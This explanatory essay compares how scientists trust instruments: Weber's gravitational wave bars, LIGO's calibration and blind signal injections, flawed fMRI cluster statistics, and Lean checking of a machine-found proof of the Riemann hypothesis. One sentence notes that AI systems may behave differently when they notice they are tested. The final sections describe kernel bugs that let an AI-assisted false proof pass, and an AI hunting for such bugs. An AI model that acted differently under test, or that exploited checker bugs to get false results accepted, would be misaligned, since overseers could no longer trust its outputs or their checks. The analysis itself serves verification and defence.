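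Nobody had a test like that for Weber's bars. *Scientific Promise* (2026) points out that he rejected any repetition that failed to find his signal. Physicists therefore could not separate whether the waves were there from whose detector worked. The other detectors differed from his, so he could always blame one of their auxiliary assumptions, as Duhem's argument allows.

According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), Collins thinks there is usually no rational way out of the regress, so scientists fall back on rules of thumb, rhetoric and pressure. In his view, negotiation among physicists ended the dispute over Weber, and the outcome was influenced by their careers and by what they thought would be useful for future work.

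### Franklin's strategies

Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, replied that physicists had made a reasoned judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, lists seven strategies that experimenters use to show that a result is sound:

- They check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena. For example, a new spectrometer should show the known lines of hydrogen.
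- They check that it shows effects that ought to be there. If a sample is dissolved in oil, the oil should appear in the reading too.
- They rule out plausible errors and other explanations.
- They use the pattern of the results. Galileo's telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly ones that moved like a small planetary system.
- They show that a well-supported theory of the phenomenon explains the result.
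- They use an apparatus whose design rests on a well-supported theory.
- They use statistics to show that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The entry adds two more ways to check an instrument, both from the philosopher Ian Hacking. An experimenter can intervene, for example by injecting fluid into a cell and checking that the cell changes shape under the microscope as expected. She can also confirm the result with a different kind of instrument, which is unlikely to produce the same false image.

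Franklin doesn't treat these checks as rules, and he accepts that a result can pass several and still be wrong. Weber's critics had calibrated their bar detectors, ruled out the most likely explanations for why they hadn't detected his signal, and exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. Franklin concludes that their results were far more credible than Weber's.

Collins answered that calibration need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrical push on a bar resembles a gravitational wave. Weber could even have rejected tests in which the gravity of a moving weight tugged at the bar, since the pull of a nearby weight is not the same as a wave from far away. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had rejected the electrical test. Collins denies ever claiming that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

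The two therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Franklin grants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the Weber case is atypical, because in most experiments the test signal is clearly adequate. The two still disagree about whether evidence or negotiation settled the dispute.

The mix-up over time zones supports Franklin, because it counts against Weber's method whatever anyone believes about gravitational waves. We can check that a detector finds nothing when there cannot be a signal, and Weber's method failed that check. This check avoids the regress, which assumes that we can judge a detector only by whether it finds waves that are there. But a detector that never finds anything would pass the check, so the critics also had to show that their bars could respond to a wave. To show this they needed the artificial pulses, and so they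 relied on the assumption that Collins says Weber could have challenged.

### How LIGO tested its detectors

Physicists soon had other evidence that gravitational waves exist. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a star that emits regular radio pulses, orbiting another star. Over the following years the orbit shrank at the rate general relativity predicts if gravitational waves are carrying energy away. Theorists had disagreed about that prediction, but *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) recounts that they were fairly willing to accept the measurements as settling the question. Physicists could therefore use a well-supported theory to predict what a signal should look like in the next generation of detectors.

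The largest of these projects is LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which has detectors at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana. Each detector splits a laser beam between two arms 4 km long and recombines the light after mirrors at the ends reflect it back. If a wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, the brightness of the recombined light changes. The first wave LIGO detected changed the relative length of the arms by about one part in 10²¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. To detect a wave, Weber's bar would have needed a proportional change over 60,000 times as large.

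The two detector sites are about 3,000 km apart, so a truck or a faulty part at one should not affect the other. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so a gravitational wave must reach the second site within 10 milliseconds of the first. Sensors also make hundreds of thousands of recordings of the equipment and its surroundings, such as ground movement and magnetic fields, so the team can look for a local cause.

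To calibrate the detectors, physicists push on the mirrors with a second laser. Light that bounces straight back off a mirror exerts a force of 2P/c, where P is its power and c is the speed of light. Each mirror weighs 40 kg and hangs on thin fibres, so it moves almost freely. If the power rises and falls by P at a frequency f, a mirror of mass m swings by approximately:

- x = 2P / [c × m × (2πf)²]

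Varying the calibration laser's power by 10 milliwatts, a few times the power of a laser pointer, at 100 hertz moves the mirror by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. This is the size of the first real signal, so the physicists can see how the detector responds to a movement that small. They rely on the US national standards institute to know the laser's power. An error in its standard would affect both sites, but the signal would still appear in both detectors, so the error would mainly distort estimates of the source's distance.

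In September 2010 a few members of the collaboration secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a wave from two merging stars or black holes. Their colleagues knew that such a test might happen, but not when. Software picked up the signal within minutes. The team nicknamed it Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They alerted astronomers, spent months on checks and calculated that noise would produce such a signal only about once in 7,000 years. They had a draft paper ready by March 2011, when they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was artificial.

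The Big Dog test checked the analysts as well as the equipment, and it was kept secret because the analysts might have acted differently if they had known the signal was a test. A mirror responds to a push in the same way whether or not the push is a test. Researchers can't assume this of AI systems that may notice when someone is testing them. But Big Dog couldn't show that a real gravitational wave would move the mirrors as the laser or the other controls did. The team relied on general relativity for that.

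### Black holes in 2015 and neutron stars in 2017

On 14 September 2015, soon after an upgrade, both detectors recorded a rising tone lasting about a fifth of a second. It reached Livingston first and Hanford 6.9 milliseconds later. The tone matched the signal that general relativity predicts from two merging black holes with about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. No secret test was under way, and the team looked for signs that someone had faked the signal.

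The team used a version of Weber's time shifts to estimate how often noise could do the same. They shifted one site's record in steps of 0.1 seconds, too long for a real wave to match across the two records, and searched again. Repeating this millions of times turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise, which contained no match as strong. They had searched for three classes of signal, so they divided that figure by three, which gave a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years. The chance of such a false alarm in 16 days was therefore at most about one in five million.

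This figure assumes that noise at the two sites is independent. If a large lightning strike, for example, disturbed both detectors at once, shifting the records would separate the two disturbances, and the team would underestimate how often false alarms occur. Statistics alone can't rule this out. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2019) explain in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* that the magnetic sensors at each site are good enough to rule out lightning as the cause of the 2015 signal.

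The best answer to the regress came on 17 August 2017, when LIGO detected two merging neutron stars, the collapsed remains of large stars. NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later, and its automatic alert went out before LIGO's. The odds that two unrelated events would match so closely in time and direction were about one in 20 million. Astronomers narrowed down the location with help from Virgo, a detector in Italy, and within half a day they found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away.

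Livingston's data also contained a loud burst of noise that overlapped the signal. The team removed it with software, and later tested the software by adding simulated neutron star signals to similar bursts and recovering them. Other instruments detected the gamma rays and the light, so a fault in LIGO's mirrors, lasers or software could not have produced them.

The merger also gave the detectors something closer to a known signal, because the distance to its galaxy could be measured from the galaxy's light. The team calculated a distance of about 130 million light years from the strength of the gravitational waves, and the two measurements matched. The check was crude, since the gravitational estimate could have been wrong by a third, but it tested the detectors' response to a real wave, which pushing on a mirror could not do.

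### The Copenhagen reanalysis

LIGO released its data so that outsiders could check the discovery. Physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen were among those who did, testing the assumption that noise at the two sites is independent. They subtracted the predicted signal from the 2015 data and compared what was left. In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017) reported that the remaining noise at Hanford and Livingston matched best when they shifted one record by about 7 milliseconds, the same delay as the signal. They agreed that the signal stood out clearly, but said the correlated noise might make the second detector's confirmation unreliable.

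Part of the explanation may lie in the predicted signal they subtracted. Let g be the real signal, w the predicted waveform, and n the noise at each site. After allowing for the delay and the different orientations of the detectors, the remainders are roughly:

- Hanford: (g − w) + n₁
- Livingston: (g − w) + n₂

If w, the waveform subtracted from both records, is exactly right, only each detector's noise remains, and the two noises should be unrelated. If w is slightly wrong, the same piece of the signal remains in both records, and what is left in them will match at the signal's delay between the detectors.

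Creswell and colleagues took a waveform from a figure in LIGO's discovery paper and described it as the best fit. But Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018) reported in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914* that LIGO had adjusted that waveform by eye to illustrate the signal. They confirmed that subtracting it left a strong correlation of 0.80 in the remaining noise, which chance would produce about once in 1,000 tries. When they instead subtracted a waveform fitted by computer, the correlation fell to 0.37, which chance would produce about four times in ten. They also noted that LIGO had not used this kind of correlation to claim the detection.

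In *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates*, Jackson, Liu and Naselsky (2019) of the Copenhagen group objected that the new waveform required a black hole spinning at almost the maximum possible speed, faster than in 99.6% of the 37,240 waveforms that fitted about as well. When they matched it to the data using their own method, the correlation rose to between 0.5 and 0.6, and they estimated the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1%. They said they took no position on the claim that black holes had merged.

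A probability of 1% is weak evidence, because the figure depends on which waveform and which stretch of data the analyst chooses. Even a real correlation could mean only that the waveform was imperfect. Green and Moffat (2017), in *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data*, did a separate analysis and found no unusual correlation between the sites. John Moffat is known for a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity, so he had no obvious reason to protect LIGO. Green and Moffat suspected that the Copenhagen group had cut off the recordings abruptly instead of fading them in and out, which can create false patterns. When they left out the fading, they got plots very similar to the group's.

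The group had also argued that quite different black holes could produce almost the same waveform. Abbott and colleagues agreed that a waveform with one black hole of 70 solar masses could be 95% similar to the best fit. But the signal was strong enough for the remaining 5% to matter, and they calculated that the data made the heavier black hole about 80 trillion times less likely.

The exchange exposed a misleading figure and prompted LIGO to explain its methods more fully. The two sides also swapped programs and data files. Because the outsiders worked with data that LIGO had already calibrated, they could look for mistakes in the analysis but had little chance of finding a fault in the calibration or a planted signal.

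### What a test signal can stand in for

By November 2025, when their fourth observing run ended, LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA had picked up about 350 candidate signals. Their catalogues include candidates that are only more likely than not to be real, so some are probably noise. In January 2025, LIGO recorded a signal very similar to its first, from 2015, but more than three times as clear. It also fitted general relativity, which makes it much harder to explain the 2015 result as chance noise.

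Nearly all the candidates are black hole mergers, which normally give off no light, so telescopes can't confirm them as they did the neutron star merger. Physicists have to argue that the two kinds of signal are alike in the ways that affect detection. This is a good argument, because both move the same mirrors by similar amounts at overlapping frequencies, and the same theory predicts both. A fault that affected only LIGO's black hole detections would be strange.

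The argument is weaker for a source that nobody has thought of. LIGO also searches for short bursts without assuming a particular waveform, but physicists can measure how well that search works only by adding signals they have invented. If a real wave differed from all of them, LIGO might miss it, and the team would have no way to know. Collins's regress still applies in this limited form, because known signals can stand in for an unknown one only if they resemble it in the relevant respects. LIGO's failure to find more black hole mergers at a given distance is therefore good evidence that few occurred there, but its failure to find something entirely new is much weaker evidence that nothing is there.

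## Brain imaging software: an error in an instrument that a whole field shared

Most researchers who scan brains rely on software that other people wrote, unlike LIGO's physicists, who built their own detectors and could test them by pushing on the mirrors. For about twenty years, hardly anyone checked the software's error rates against real scans. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson reported that these rates were often several times higher than they should have been.

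### How a scan becomes a claim about the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When brain cells become more active, the body sends them blood carrying more oxygen than they use. Blood with oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood without it, so the scanner's signal rises slightly, peaking about five seconds after the activity.

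The scanner records the signal every two or three seconds in each voxel, a small box of tissue typically about 3 mm across. Software then corrects for head movements, fits every brain to a standard shape and blurs the images slightly to reduce noise. For each voxel, the software calculates how closely the signal followed the timing of a task, such as 10 seconds of finger tapping followed by 10 seconds of rest. It then combines the participants' results and colours in the voxels where chance is unlikely to explain the match.

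Chance is hard to rule out because there are so many voxels, roughly 50,000 in a typical scan according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. Even if only one voxel in 1,000 passed the test by chance, about 50 would pass in a brain that wasn't responding to the task at all. A much stricter test for every voxel would miss a lot of real activity, so most researchers look for clusters of neighbouring voxels instead:

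- They set a threshold for single voxels, such as p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, which noise alone would push 1 voxel in 100 or 1 in 1,000 past.
- They keep a cluster of these voxels only if it is so large that noise would produce one that size, anywhere in the brain, in at most 5% of studies.

To work out how large a cluster could appear by chance, the software needs a description of the noise. Noise in neighbouring voxels tends to be correlated, and the further this correlation extends, the larger the chance clusters. The developers of the three most popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, assumed that the correlation between two voxels' noise falls with the distance d between them along a bell curve, exp(−d²/2b²), where b sets the curve's width. They also assumed that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain.

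Most users seem to have left the choice of statistical threshold to the software's developers. An earlier version of the paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), cites a review of 484 studies. About 70% of those that used SPM kept its default threshold for single voxels, 0.001, and about 65% of those that used FSL kept its default, 0.01. Nothing about the brain explains why SPM users and FSL users would need different thresholds.

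### Testing the software on people at rest

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson needed scans for which they already knew the correct result. They used scans that other laboratories had put online, of 499 healthy people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, scanned while they had no task to do. They gave the software the timing of a task that nobody had performed. In some analyses they drew a random group of people and looked for a response to this imaginary task. In others they divided a group at random and looked for a difference between the halves. Any significant cluster had to be a false positive, just as any match LIGO's team found after shifting one detector's record had to be noise.

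They ran 3 million analyses, in batches of 1,000 with different settings. At the nominal rate of 5%, about 50 analyses in each batch should have produced a false positive. The packages met this standard when they tested voxels one at a time, and were often stricter than necessary. They did much worse when they tested clusters. In *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, summarised the rates for all three packages as mostly 5–15% at the stricter voxel threshold of 0.001 and 15–40% at 0.01. The worst combination of settings gave a rate of 70%. Many researchers had instead used an informal rule, accepting any cluster of at least 10 voxels that each passed 0.001. With nearly all the software, that rule produced a false positive in 50–90% of analyses.

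Eklund's team also tried a permutation test, in which a program shuffles people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. This shows how large chance clusters get in that data, without assuming a shape for the noise. The test gave false positives about 5% of the time when comparing two groups, but was less reliable when looking for a response in a single group.

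Flandin and Friston, who develop SPM, raised an objection in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2016) based on the fact that a resting brain is still active. They pointed out that everyone had the same imaginary task timing, so any change common to all the scans might look like a response. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols therefore gave each person a different random timing, and the error rates didn't fall. The objection also has little force for comparisons between random groups, because a change common to everyone cancels out.

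### Two failed assumptions and a bug

In real scans, the correlation between voxels doesn't fall away as fast as the bell curve. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits better:

- correlation at distance d = a × exp(−d²/2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−d/c)

Researchers estimate a, b and c from their own scans. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a study from August 2026, gives a = 0.72, b = 3.4 mm and c = 12.1 mm. With these values, voxels 15 mm apart still have a correlation of about 0.08. If the correlation followed a bell curve that falls to one half at the same distance as the mixture, it would be about 0.0004. Large clusters therefore appear by chance more often than the developers had allowed for. A lenient voxel threshold makes clusters larger, which probably explains why the rates were worst at 0.01.

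The noise is also smoother in some places than in others. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain where the noise is especially smooth.

While testing the packages, the team also found a programming error about 15 years old in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that calculates the minimum cluster size. The program fills an imaginary brain with random noise, blurs it, rescales it and counts the clusters. The blurring treated everything outside the volume as zero, which weakened the noise near the edges and made the rescaling inaccurate, so the program set this minimum slightly too low. AFNI's developers logged the change as "MINOR" when they fixed the bug in May 2015.

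That description was fair. In one example, fixing the bug lowered the false positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at the lenient voxel threshold, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at the strict one. But a bug is easier to explain than a correlation curve. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines such as *Wired*'s "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question".

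The way researchers chose their software may have made the bug more harmful. According to Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), a growning number of papers used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis and then switched to AFNI's program for the final correction, apparently because it gave "better results". Researchers who choose software by how many findings it gives them will tend to pick a program whose errors inflate that number.

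### How many papers were affected

*Cluster failure* originally said that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, which was roughly the number of papers on fMRI ever published. Nichols soon regretted this. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, he made a rough estimate from surveys of the literature. About 80% of the papers contained original data, and 59% of those corrected for the number of tests. Of those, 79% used clusters, and 24% of that group used a voxel threshold of 0.01 or more lenient:

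- 40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal at first refused to publish a correction, saying it changed the interpretation and not the facts, but then agreed. In 2018 the team put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 papers. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had not corrected for the number of tests, a more serious fault unrelated to the software's assumptions.

Even the smaller figures are counts of papers that used a faulty method, and many of those papers may still have reached the right conclusion. A very large cluster would usually remain significant under a better test, but a borderline one might not. When the team reanalysed a real study of how people process words and objects, one cluster had a p-value of 0.018 by FSL's standard method and 0.249 by the permutation test.

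The developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues, called the paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" in their letter *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017). They objected that the figure of 70% was the worst result from thousands of simulations, and said that by the same standard the permutation test had a false positive rate of up to 40%. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson conceded in their *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al.* (2017) that quoting the highest rate had given too pessimistic a view. They added that they could not have found the bug if AFNI's code had not been public.

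Flandin and Friston went further and argued that the results supported the theory behind SPM. They said the theory holds only for strict voxel thresholds and that its failure at lenient ones was well known. They were right about the theory, but even if specialists knew about the problem, the many FSL users who kept the default threshold of 0.01 did not. These users depended on the software and could not tell that they were using the method outside the range where it worked.

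### Why repeating a study didn't expose the problem

A laboratory that repeated someone else's experiment with the same package had the same inflated chance of a false positive. It could not notice the error, because in an ordinary study nobody knows the right answer, and a false cluster looks like a real one.

A formula from statistics shows how much a shared error limits the value of repetition. Suppose k readings each have the same variance, a measure of how widely they scatter around the truth, and any two have a correlation of r because part of their error is common to both. Then:

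- variance of the average = variance of one reading × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the errors in ten readings are independent, their correlation r is 0 and the average has 0.10 of a single reading's variance. If r = 0.5, the average has (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55 of that variance, which makes it slightly less precise than the average of two independent readings. More readings hardly help, because the fraction never falls below r. Shared errors also limit what a novice learns from experts who copy one another, or from AI models that make the same mistakes.

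The faults in the brain software mostly made false clusters more common without determining where they appeared, so repeating a study could still weed some out. But people would have overestimated how well that worked. If an effect doesn't exist and the false positive rate is 5%, two studies will both find a cluster somewhere in the brain about once in 400 tries. At 30%, they will do so about once in 11. The clusters would also have to be in the same place to look like a successful replication, but this was more likely than it should have been because false clusters favoured certain regions.

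### Seventy teams and one dataset

If everyone uses the same method, nobody can see how much the answer depends on it. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans to analyse however they liked. The scans were taken while 108 people decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to the possible gains or losses. No two teams used the same sequence of steps, according to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*.

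According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% of teams answered yes for one hypothesis and about 6% did for each of three others, but for each of the remaining five the share was between about a fifth and 37%. At these rates, two teams picked at random would disagree on nearly three of the nine hypotheses. A reader who saw only one team's paper would have had no sign of this disagreement.

The teams agreed more closely before they reduced their results to yes or no. *Go Figure* stresses that a large group of them had produced strongly correlated brain maps, and argues that people who cite the study usually leave this out. Two teams can have almost the same map and still give opposite answers if a cluster lies just above one team's threshold and just below the other's. This is a good reason to publish the whole map, but the disagreement still matters because most readers remember only whether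 a region was active. The choice of software can also influence the final result. Bowring, Maumet and Nichols found this when they reran three published studies in AFNI, FSL and SPM, as they describe in an *Erratum* (2020) to an earlier paper.

Agreement among the 70 teams would have been weaker evidence than agreement among 70 independent experiments, because all the teams used data from the same 108 people and the same scanner. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 70 results would have 0.51 of a single team's variance, only slightly less than the 0.55 for ten teams. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* presents a method for combining many analyses of the same data, but the method assumes that every analysis is correct, so it would not detect a wrong assumption shared by all the teams.

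### When varied evidence confirms less

It seems obvious that a second, independent instrument should confirm a claim more strongly than a second reading from the first one. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it has exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability ρ, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. If a researcher gets two positive reports, they support the claim more strongly when they come from two instruments only if:

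- 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − ρ) > 0

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and a is 0.1, which makes the left side −0.26. If the researcher starts out 10% confident in the claim, two positive reports from one instrument should raise her confidence to 83%, while one from each of two instruments should raise it only to 76%. A useless instrument would give two positive reports only once in 100 tries, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works. If a is 0.5, the left side is 0.3, and her confidence should rise to 28% with two instruments but only to 23% with one.

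Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen when a single instrument of doubtful quality gives positive reports on two different predictions, because the researcher may start to suspect that it would do so whether or not the predictions were true.

The first exception applies only if useless instruments give random results. Brain imaging software usually gives the same answer every time it analyses the same data, and its errors lean the same way in every study. Thousands of positive results from one package were therefore poor evidence that its statistics were sound. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, considered instruments with a consistent bias instead and found that variety is then an advantage again, although new exceptions arise when the instruments are only partly independent.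 Three packages that made the same assumption about noise were only partly independent.

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models a bad instrument's report carries no information. The objection applies well to fMRI. If a package finds 80% of real effects and has a false positive rate of 30%, a significant cluster is still evidence of a real effect, but far weaker than it would be if the rate were 5%.

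### What has changed by 2026

The software has improved. AFNI now offers the mixture of curves and a permutation test, so all three packages support permutation tests. In Cox and colleagues' own tests, the mixture lowered false positive rates, but often not to 5%. The improvements also help only if researchers use them. The 2026 dementia study used AFNI's new curve and based its main results on a voxel threshold of 0.001, but it also reported results at the looser threshold of 0.01. Most older papers will never be reanalyzed, because their authors didn't keep or share the data.

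Sharing is now more common, and both the 2016 test and the discovery of the bug depended on it. But shared data can also be misused. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how a journal asked the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a paper, and she recognised from the abstract that it used brain scans she had put online four years earlier. Few papers that misuse shared data will happen to be sent to the person who produced it.

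Some researchers now run many versions of an analysis to see whether the result holds. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Poldrack, 2026) presents an AI system that does this for brain imaging, with limits on what the system may claim from the results. This work does not settle whether the older findings were right. *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that several foundational findings have not held up in later research. Faulty cluster statistics and small numbers of participants may both be partly to blame.

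Researchers have also begun to test an assumption made before any statistical analysis, that a stronger signal means a more active region. *Standard brain scans might misread oxygen metabolism in large portions of the cortex* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which the signal moved in the opposite direction from oxygen use in nearly half of the regions that responded. SPM, FSL and AFNI all start from that signal. If the finding holds up, 70 teams using 70 different methods could all wrongly conclude that a region had become more active.

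## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis: trusting 17 million lines that nobody can read

Brain researchers could not recognise a false cluster by looking at it, because nobody knew the right answer. A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so in principle anyone with enough skill and patience can check it. In practice, mathematicians depend on one another too. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result.

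Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function has well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. This sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from its expected value.

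On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof also covers the same hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without an ordinary paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a prose version Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge acknowledged he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. At ten seconds a line and 1,750 hours a year, one person would need about 27 years to read the code once.

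Hardwig held that a chain of people deferring to one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. In this case nobody, not even the author, had read the evidence from end to end. Yet within a day the maintainers of Lean and its main library had certified, on good grounds, that the proof was correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. A user writes definitions, then a statement that uses them, then a proof of the statement. Most people write the proof as short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Because the kernel rejects any faulty step, mistakes in the rest of Lean should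 do no harm, and it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or whether they found it by guessing.

The kernel can't check that a definition means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes:

- Definition: the gap between p and q is p − q.
- Statement: for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, whose gap is at most 2.
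- Proof: take any prime p above N and any prime q above p. Their gap is 0.

In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 11 is 0. Every step of the proof is correct, and the kernel would accept it. But because the definition is faulty, the author has shown only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a similar example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone who states the theorem for Lean's natural numbers, forgetting that they include 0, will write a false statement, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of that statement but accept a valid disproof, and a careless reader might think that Fermat was wrong.

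### The four checks

Buzzard's post listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis eight days later, so Buzzard could not have chosen the questions to suit it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four.

Does the statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? For this the communities relied on people. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had read it carefully:

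- For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition that s is not 1 has what *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) calls a "somewhat embarrassing" history. The zeta function has no value at 1, but it is convenient in Lean to give a function a value everywhere, so the definition assigns a meaningless one there. David Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the meaningless value were 0, the statement would be trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll had to do a delicate calculation to find that the value was ½(γ − log 4π), or roughly −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Since this is not 0, the first version was right, but only by luck. They warned that an AI might one day "prove" or "disprove" a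 famous conjecture through a slip of this kind.

Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function has properties mathematicians have known for centuries, such as ζ(2) = π²/6. These proofs test the definition much as reference samples test a laboratory instrument, because a badly wrong definition would be unlikely to give the right answers. Some other theorems rely on definitions that are harder to check. The startup Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions.

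One check is whether the code compiles. Compiling turns the source into the detailed form that the kernel checks, and it stops at any error. Proofs this long need powerful computers to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, the communities relied on dozens of volunteers with large computers, who all obtained the same exported file. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the code, compiled without an error on the day of the announcement.

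The code could prove a different statement with the same name as the Riemann hypothesis. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine the zeta function or add an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. If the Riemann hypothesis were added as an axiom, the proof would be one line long. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

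Finally, the communities relied on several kernels to check that the proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted every module in Sutherland's run. So did lean4lean, although five modules needed more computing steps than it normally allows. A kernel called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, accepted the whole exported proof in 28 minutes. A newer kernel, con-leche, accepted the export's 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. The exported file is plain data, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with the programs that checked it.

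### Bugs in the checkers

Four months earlier, two of these kernels had accepted a false proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let the same proof through. Kiran Gopinathan soon reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis.

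The developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and the newest version of nanoda would have caught the false proof. But lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its author had copied that part of the design. As with the brain imaging packages, a second program adds little where it has the same bugs as the first. A researcher at OpenAI then used a specialised security AI to look for more bugs in the official kernel, and it found several, all of which nanoda caught.

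Separate checkers protect less well against an opponent than against accidents. Suppose two checkers each miss one false proof in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. An accidental false proof will get past both about once in 10,000 times. But an AI that searches for bugs needs only one usable bug in each checker. If each has a 50% chance of containing one, the search could succeed a quarter of the time. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them.

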